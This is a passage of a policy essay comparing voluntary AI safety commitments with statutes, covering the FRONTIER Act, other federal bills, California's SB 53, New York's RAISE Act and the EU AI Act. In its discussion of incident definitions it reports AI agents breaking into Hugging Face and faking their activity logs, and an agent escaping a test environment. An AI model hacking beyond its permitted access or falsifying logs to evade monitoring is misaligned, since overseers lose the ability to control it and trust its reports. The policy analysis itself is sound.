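Voluntary arrangements can favour incumbents too. Amodei wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that rival developers could coordinate a slowdown, and Sacks accused the companies of wanting it "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Cohere, a smaller developer, objected to Anthropic's call for AI companies to set joint safety standards (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). A small developer can at least comment publicly on a proposed federal regulation, but not on the August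 framework, which is unpublished. The cost of compliance is a reason to keep duties cheap and proportionate, whether they come from a statute or from an agreement among the largest companies.

### Existing law

1. Hacking, fraud and deceiving customers are already illegal, and companies that sell dangerous products can face lawsuits.
2. Fear of prosecution, damages and lost customers makes companies careful.
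3. AI therefore needs no new statute.

If this argument were right, even a flexible new statute would be unnecessary. But the argument is that older statutes and court-made liability rules are enough, not that voluntary commitments are.

Trump made the argument on 14 September: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The next day Jensen Huang told the Dreamforce conference, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026). He thought market forces would stop companies from releasing unsafe products.

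Huang was more moderate in Scotland two days later. According to *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that governments should regulate products built with AI, that fields such as healthcare and transport already had rules, and that governments should add new laws when needed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had taken a similar position in New Delhi that February, when he called for rules by sector with "smart updates to existing frameworks", as the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Both positions leave room for new legislation, but they also leave a gap, because a frontier model does not belong to any sector until somebody uses it.

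Sacks relies mainly on product liability, which lets people sue over harm from defective products. This can be a powerful incentive for a company with a lot of money to lose. But courts award damages after the harm has happened, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any developer could pay. Victims may also need records that only the developer has. Sharma found that plaintiffs had little success suing technology companies, although the 2026 lawsuits may change that.

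Product liability is also a poor fit for accidents that happen before there is any product. Victims can still sue a developer for carelessness, and computer-crime laws apply to unreleased software. But the main hacking offences generally require intent, which is hard to prove if no employee meant an AI agent to break in.

Europe is strengthening liability through legislation. From 9 December 2026, Constantin explains, EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim will not have to prove that its maker was careless. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Making liability as strong in the United States may therefore require a new statute.

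The AI critic Gary Marcus supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation (Marcus, 2026, *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*). The two can work together, since a duty to report accidents would give victims evidence for a lawsuit, and the threat of a lawsuit would give developers another reason to prevent accidents. Even Sacks, who firmly opposes an approval process, does not rely on existing law alone. In an interview with Bloomberg on 14 September, he was open to limited regulation, including transparency and audit standards, as long as the auditors were truly independent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*).

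### Commitments first, law later

The arguments from speed, expertise and premature rules are more persuasive for delaying a statute than for never passing one. Companies could try out different safeguards, and Congress could later require those that worked. Several Republican senators seem to have something like this in mind. Josh Hawley was glad that the administration was testing models informally but wanted "a little more process around it", and his bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run a testing programme. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, is helping to write another AI bill. The concern he raised in September was whether it could win bipartisan support, according to Roll Call.

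Defenders of commitments could also put more emphasis on the drawbacks of delegating oversight to an agency. The agency has to compete with AI companies to hire staff who can evaluate frontier models. A president who dislikes the law can appoint an agency head who barely uses the agency's powers. Congress also has to define those powers clearly, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute after the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision. These drawbacks are serious, but Congress can still write the most basic duties, such as reporting accidents, directly into the law.

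The plan to legislate later includes no agreed point at which Congress would act. Phifer reported that Johnson told NBC he would call the House back to vote on AI rules "if we had a solution", but Johnson also complained that the companies could not agree on one. If Congress waits until the developers agree and their models stop changing, it may wait indefinitely.

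## The case for a statute

Supporters of a statute doubt that AI companies will ever settle on strict rules by themselves, because each can gain from looser ones. Supporters in Congress include Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Lori Trahan, who wrote a House bill with Jay Obernolte. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy nonprofit in Washington, campaigns for enforceable federal rules. Some of the people who would have to obey such a law also want one. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) described prominent figures in the field calling for stronger government oversight. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models.

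### Promises that become expensive

In June 2025, Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times for a law to make sure Anthropic and its main rivals kept publishing information about their safety tests. The companies already did this, but he thought their incentives might change as models became more powerful.

A company usually makes a promise before it becomes hard to keep. Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model for two months, and a rival then announces that it will release a similar model next week. The developer could lose a large share of its customers if it keeps the promise, but it can rewrite its policy that afternoon and risk only criticism.

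Under the FRONTIER Act, Trahan and Obernolte's bill, a large developer could still rewrite its safety framework, but it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days after a major change. The new version would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department, and the developer would break the law if it ignored whichever version was in force.

### Why two careful companies might both release early

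Competition can lead companies to break a promise even if they all made it sincerely. Suppose companies A and B have each finished a similar model, and each can release it now or test it for two more months. The table shows each company's expected profit in millions of dollars. The numbers are invented and account for the lawsuits and lost customers that might follow an accident.

| | B tests | B releases now |
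|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 20, B earns 150 |
| **A releases now** | A earns 150, B earns 20 | A earns 60, B earns 60 |

The two companies face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more if both test (100) than if both release now (60). But if B tests, A earns 150 by releasing now and only 100 by testing. If B releases now, A earns 60 by also releasing now and only 20 by testing. A therefore earns more by releasing now, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both release now and earn 60 each.

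Now suppose a law imposes a fine of $70 million on any company that releases before the two months are up.

| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 20, B earns 80 |
| **A releases now** | A earns 80, B earns 20 | A loses 10, B loses 10 |

Testing is now better for A whatever B does, since 100 is more than 80 and 20 is more than a loss of 10. Both companies therefore test, neither pays the fine, and both earn more than they did without the law. This is why a developer can sincerely ask for a rule that restricts it, provided the rule restricts its rivals too.

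The fine has to be larger than what a company gains by releasing first. In this example, A gains $50 million by releasing early if B tests, and $40 million if B also releases early, so the fine must be above $50 million. With a fine of $45 million, A would test if it expected B to release early, but not if it expected B to test, so one of the two would probably still release early.

A company will also consider how likely it is to have to pay the fine. If that probability is *p* and the fine is *F* million dollars, the law deters the company when *p* × *F* is more than 50. With a one in four chance of paying, the fine would have to exceed $200 million.

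The FRONTIER Act would allow a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. If a court treated a release two months early as a 60-day violation, the maximum penalty would be about $60 million. That would deter the companies in the example, which stand to gain $50 million, only if they thought they had at least an 83% chance of paying it in full. Actual gains from being first could be far larger. A million dollars a day is about a fifth of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion over three years, but only about 2% for one that earns ten times as much. The bill partly addresses this by letting the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, which a company cannot treat as just another cost.

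The example leaves out that companies release many models. If A releases early this year, B can do so next year, and fear of that could keep both testing without a law. Suppose each company tests until the other releases early, then stops testing for good. With the profits in the first table, testing is the more profitable choice if a company values next year's profit at more than about 56% of this year's. Most companies would easily meet that condition, so the argument for a penalty is weaker than in the single-round version.

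But this kind of cooperation works only if each company can see how long the other has tested, and the Accord does not require anyone to publish audit results. Cooperation also becomes fragile if a company believes one very powerful model could put it permanently ahead, because that company would then care much less about later rounds. An agreement between competitors to delay their products may also raise antitrust problems, while a statute requiring the delay does not.

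The profits in the table also exclude the harm an accident would do to the public. If the companies expected to lose little from accidents, they might be content to race, but the public would still be in danger. This reason for a penalty therefore applies whether or not the companies want one.

### Companies that never signed

A third company that had promised nothing could release its model while A and B were still testing theirs. The signatories of a voluntary accord can only hope this does not happen, or stop testing if it does. The FRONTIER Act would apply to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That wording could cover a foreign developer that does business in the United States, although it would be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

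The bill would also reveal which companies operate at this scale, because large developers would have to register and disclose their main owners. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, cites SSI as an example of a company that reveals little. SSI had a reported value of $32 billion and roughly 320 words on its website. However, the bill counts a developer as large only if it had more than $50 million in revenue over three years, as well as $1 billion in spending on AI. A company that spent billions on training before it sold anything would not have to register or publish a safety framework.

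### The power to see and to stop

The June 2026 order makes both early access and any delay voluntary for the developer, but officials most need powers of their own when a developer refuses.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

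According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding that the danger remained. If the developer demanded a hearing, the government would quickly have to hold one and justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime. This power differs from licensing because a developer would not need approval for an ordinary release.

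### Rules that outsiders can read

Supporters of a statute also object to how the White House made its August framework. ARI, quoted by Nolan, said that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Trahan wanted a civilian agency, not the national security agencies, to govern AI "where it can be seen and questioned". In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards after what they considered haphazard responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

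Some opponents of regulation share part of this complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration's closed-door system might be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. A developer that thinks a published rule is unreasonable can argue against it and, in many cases, challenge it in court. Doing either is much harder if the rule is secret and officially optional.

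Companies can influence private talks in ways the public does not see. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who signed the Accord, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. This does not prove the money affected the Accord, and companies lobby Congress too. But a bill has a public text and named sponsors, so critics can at least see what the lobbyists obtained.

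Some information would stay confidential under a statute. The FRONTIER Act would let developers black out trade secrets and security details in their reports, and it would keep accident reports confidential. Officials would give Congress only anonymised totals each year.

### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

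- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the police or another law enforcement agency.
- A large developer would publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent firm each year to audit whether it had done so, and normally report every three months on catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.
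- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the government. This body would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, at least every six months.

This kind of verification would fill a gap in the Accord, whose auditors check only whether controls work as the company intended. A verifier would also have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But the benchmark is fairly loose, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that expected enormous benefits could accept a very high risk.

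The definition of a critical safety incident is broader than that of catastrophic risk. It includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, even if nobody is harmed. A developer whose agent escaped from a test environment, as happened in 2026, would probably have to report it within three days. An earlier version of the bill allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

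One flaw in the bill is that officials could raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation, but not lower it. Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The bill does at least count compute from later training as well as the original run.

The FRONTIER Act makes some provision for a president who does not want to enforce it. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue developers themselves. In exchange, states could no longer impose their own new duties on developers in the areas the bill covers, which would displace frontier safety laws such as California's. The bill would also make the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so no other official could step in on those grounds if the Secretary refused to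 act. ARI welcomed the bill only in part, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates.

In July 2026 Warner introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, one of two different bills he has proposed. It would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A developer that refused would pay at least $100,000 for each day its model stayed available. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* that the developer would not need approval to release the model or have to fix any problems the NSA found. The bill defines a frontier model by how well it performs dangerous tasks, including after modification, which avoids the problem of an outdated compute threshold.

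In September Warner tried to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI Safety Board and require access to models 45 days before release, compared with at most 30 days under the June order. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases.

Republican senator John Kennedy has proposed a much simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. The idea suits a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw one after its release.

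An older bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a compulsory testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that did not comply, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Hawley's and Warner's bills each set a minimum fine, while the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum. A minimum is a more reliable deterrent because it rules out a token fine.

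| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would add | Progress by 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Audits, licensed verifiers, accident reports, emergency orders | Referred to House committees on 23 July |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Warner (D) | NSA access 21 days before release | Introduced in July |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D) | A safety board, access 45 days before release, accident reports | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September |
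| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | A kill switch that the company controls | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |

Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and ban superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

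### Two objections on the Senate floor

Kennedy and Warner both tried to pass their bills by unanimous consent. Under this procedure, a senator asks the chamber to agree to a bill, and it passes without a recorded vote unless someone objects. One senator can block a bill this way, so a failed request does not show how many senators support it. The normal route is much slower, because a bill usually needs time in committee, days of debate and 60 of the 100 votes to end that debate. Senators use unanimous consent for uncontroversial business, and sometimes to make an opponent object in public.

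Rand Paul, a Republican, objected to Kennedy's bill on 16 September. He thought Congress should understand the technology better first, and he worried that an open-ended rule would affect search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. The next day he told reporters that regulating a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

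Paul's point about procedure was reasonable, because unanimous consent would have skipped the hearings where someone could have asked what counts as an "advanced" model. His point about doctors is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which covers companies that spend enormous sums training models, not the clinics that use them. Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because he feared another study would delay action.

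Ted Cruz stopped Warner's bill on 29 September, the day Trump and the six companies signed the Accord. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, attributed the account of the objection to Warner's office. Cruz was negotiating his own AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had reached a standstill. Cruz told them that he wanted to move forward and was frustrated by the delay, but that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He may well have objected to Warner's bill because he wanted his own to go through committee first.

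Warner promised to keep trying. He expected Congress to be away until after the elections of 3 November, and Cruz said any committee vote on his own bill would have to wait until then. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Public opinion in September 2026

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September asked Americans about the companies' conduct and the pace of AI. The Straits Times carried two of the results:

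- On whether AI companies had done enough to prevent serious harm to society, 73% worried that they had not.
- On whether slowing AI development would be good, 55% said that it would.

The first result counts against the view that the companies' promises have already reassured the public. But neither result is about a statute, and a person could share the worry and still prefer that companies fix the problem themselves. The pollsters also asked their questions shortly after a run of alarming news about rogue AI agents and before the Accord existed, so the results cannot show whether the Accord changed anyone's mind.

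### If Congress cannot agree

The most common practical objection is that Congress will not pass any of this, and the evidence for it is good. Senate leaders and technology executives met to plan AI legislation in 2023, but WFMD reported three years later that Congress had still put no guardrails on AI development. Kennedy himself found "no appetite in my caucus to do anything". Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on their bill almost a year after Hawley introduced it (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

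Deadlock in Congress may show that a statute is unlikely, but it does not show that one is unnecessary. If only a law can make an unwilling company open its records, that remains true even when the Senate cannot pass one. Deadlock does not give the NSA the power to stop a release, and it does not bring a seventh company into the Accord.

If the deadlock delays a statute for years, better audits and a published framework deserve more effort now, because they may be all the oversight there is. Supporters of a statute also face a difficult choice about what to accept. A federal law with low fines and a threshold that officials cannot lower might pass more easily than a strong one, but if it also displaced state laws, it could leave some developers with fewer duties than they have today.

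## The case for putting law behind companies' own rules

Some supporters of a statute favor co-regulation, in which companies or their industry draft the detailed rules and a law makes them enforceable. For frontier AI, this usually means each developer writes its own safety framework and the law requires it to publish and follow the framework. California, New York and the European Union have passed such laws, but Congress has not.

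Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 53, came to support putting law behind companies' own rules as a compromise. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a kill switch and annual outside audits, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A report by Newsom's expert group then emphasized transparency and reporting, which may have encouraged Wiener to try again along those lines, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Anthropic supported the new bill, while two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to California State Assembly staff. OpenAI also opposed it. But in August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, which it wanted strengthened, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to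 strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) opens with findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that some gave too little information or gave it inconsistently. Legislators wanted to "leverage industry expertise" and avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier. Under this approach, developers choose the tests and can revise them quickly, but the law stops them from dropping the whole practice when it becomes expensive. The approach has also been easier to enact than the stricter SB 1047.

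### How a promise can gain legal force

A company's promise can have some legal force even without a new statute. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if:

1. a company says something, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead customers;
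2. those customers are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
3. the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose.

Suppose a developer's website states that outside experts test every model for biological dangers, but the developer sells a model that no outsider has tested. If customers chose the model partly because of that claim, the FTC would have a fairly good case. Its case would be much weaker if the website had promised outside testing "where appropriate", and it would probably have none if the developer had made no claims about testing. The developer could also announce a new policy before its next release. Section 5 of the FTC Act therefore discourages false safety claims, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend vague ones.

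The FTC generally responds to a first deception by obtaining an order, and heavy fines usually come only if the company then violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. Customers cannot sue under Section 5, so enforcement depends on whether the FTC chooses to act. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to make sure that investigations begun under Biden did not unduly burden AI innovation.

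State attorneys general can enforce similar state laws. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office used one to accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The Florida Attorney General's Office had already sued over claims that ChatGPT was safe.

Securities law protects investors in much the same way. Rule 10b-5 prohibits untrue statements of material fact and misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities. Investors can sue for their losses, but they must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Courts also tend to dismiss suits over vague ideals. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out a case against Hewlett-Packard because it considered the company's ethics code aspirational. Companies face more legal risk when they make specific claims.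 In 2024 a judge let regulators pursue the software company SolarWinds over a statement on its website about its security practices, although the regulators dropped the case the next year.

However, investors' losses are a poor measure of public danger. If a company broke a safety promise and released a risky model but its share price rose, its shareholders would have no losses to sue over. Companies also face little risk of a shareholder suit for saying nothing, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements.

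A government can also bargain for a promise when a company needs its cooperation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated with OpenAI for months over its plan to restructure and won concessions meant to ensure it would prioritise safety, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Bonta had this leverage because OpenAI, unlike most of its rivals, began as a charity.

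A statute on safety frameworks fills several of these gaps. It requires developers to publish a framework, and they can be in violation even if they misled no customer or investor.

### Three laws in outline

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
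| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; report incidents | The same, plus registration and fees | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report incidents |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
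| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

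For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, while the European maximum is $300 million. Unlike the federal FRONTIER Act, California's law also does not count each day as a separate violation.

### California's SB 53

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

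Every frontier developer publishes a short report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outsiders took part. Seven companies had promised the White House similar reports in 2023. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months, though they can propose another reasonable schedule.

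SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This is broader than Section 5, because the attorney general does not have to show that a false statement could have affected anyone's purchase. But the penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must report incidents and obey the ban on false statements, but the clause sets no fine for violating either requirement.

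The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

Another part of the definition might have fitted better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and Mission Local reported that the agents had faked some of their activity logs. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that a hacking test is not designed to provoke deception, but the catastrophe requirement would still be a serious obstacle.

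OpenAI has asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. By Constantin's account, it wants a narrow definition of such incidents, centred on a model that gets past another organisation's security and compromises its confidential information. That definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not obviously a model that escaped and did nothing to anyone else's data.

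Only the Legislature can change SB 53's definitions. From 2027 the Department of Technology will recommend updates every year, and the Future of Privacy Forum thought these recommendations would give the law some flexibility.

Under California law, non-binding federal guidance on incident reporting could become enforceable without a vote in Congress, though only against developers that choose to follow it. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal document, binding or not, if its standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but if it does so and fails to meet the document's standards, it violates California law.

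### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. The act's text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats much of SB 53 word for word, including the ten topics.

An earlier version of the act was considerably stronger. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that they themselves had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState. It would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the audit, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendments removed both provisions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE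 Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

What remains of New York's law is still somewhat stricter than California's. The 72-hour reporting deadline begins once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait until it has finished investigating. The new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to the timetable for reports on internal use. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, so under California officials' interpretation, a developer would not have had to report the Hugging Face attack in New York either.

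A large developer will also need a current disclosure statement on file before it can develop, deploy or run a frontier model in the state. According to PolicyRisk, the statement lists the company's main owners, and the company can be fined $1,000 a day if the statement is missing or false. The fine is trivial for such a company. The fees developers must pay may matter more, because they fund the office and partly protect it from budget cuts.

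The office can also write regulations, whereas California's law allows rulemaking only for a few narrow purposes. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned that both states' laws could be prime targets of the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws, so the office may not have long to use this power.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

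In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties and a code of practice supplies most of the detail. The act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

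These duties are brief and general. Independent experts therefore drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter requires a safety framework and sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

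The code can be specific. A framework must state who in the company is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must then give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Even so, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses a full legal analysis and a checklist to explain what this division of responsibilities means in practice.

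A company that does not sign the code must still comply with the act and show the Commission by other adequate means that it does. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. No Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories.

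Meta's case shows how a code backed by law differs from a purely voluntary agreement such as the Accord. By not signing, Meta avoided the code's detailed measures, but it still had to assess and reduce its models' risks. It now has to persuade the Commission that its own method is good enough, which may take more work than signing would have.

### What officials had enforced by December 2026

The Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines took effect on 2 August, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. About three weeks later, on 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about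 their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the office very cooperative before then.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not identify the recipients. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog, put the number of providers at more than 30. A request falls far short of a finding that a company broke the law, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores it or gives a misleading answer, a power that the NSA lacks.

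Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. The attack led to no legal notice in California, mainly because the state's law defines incidents differently from the AI Act.

California's law, SB 53, had produced fewer visible results. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this and called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

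The California Attorney General's Office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). When Bonta sued in November, the front page of his complaint listed laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53, the new law on frontier AI. For this attack, at least, the older, more general laws were more useful to the state.

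### Whether a company can comply with a weak framework

The main objection to these laws is that a developer can satisfy them by promising very little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as a duty to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The developer may also change the plan.

The wording of SB 53 largely supports this. A framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, but the law does not set a minimum number of tests, a level of acceptable risk or a result that would prevent release. A developer could write that it accepts a substantial risk of catastrophe in exchange for commercial benefits. If it then followed that policy and reported its test results accurately, it would probably comply.

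The duty to follow the framework may encourage weak promises. Suppose one developer promises two months of outside testing and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both test for three weeks, only the first has clearly broken the law. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex involved a similar ambiguity. OpenAI read its framework as requiring extra safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking skills with an ability to work alone for long periods, while its critics thought the hacking skills were enough. If a court accepted ambiguity as a defence, other developers would have a reason to keep their frameworks ambiguous.

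Publication does discourage developers from weakening their frameworks, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare them, and a developer that weakens its own has to explain why. This matters most for companies that care about their reputation, which were already the most likely to publish a decent framework.

Defenders of co-regulation reply that a law can set minimum contents for companies' frameworks. All three laws do this to some degree. To compare them, suppose a framework states, "We use outside experts when we consider it appropriate."

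- In California, this probably meets the requirement to describe how the developer approaches outside assessment.
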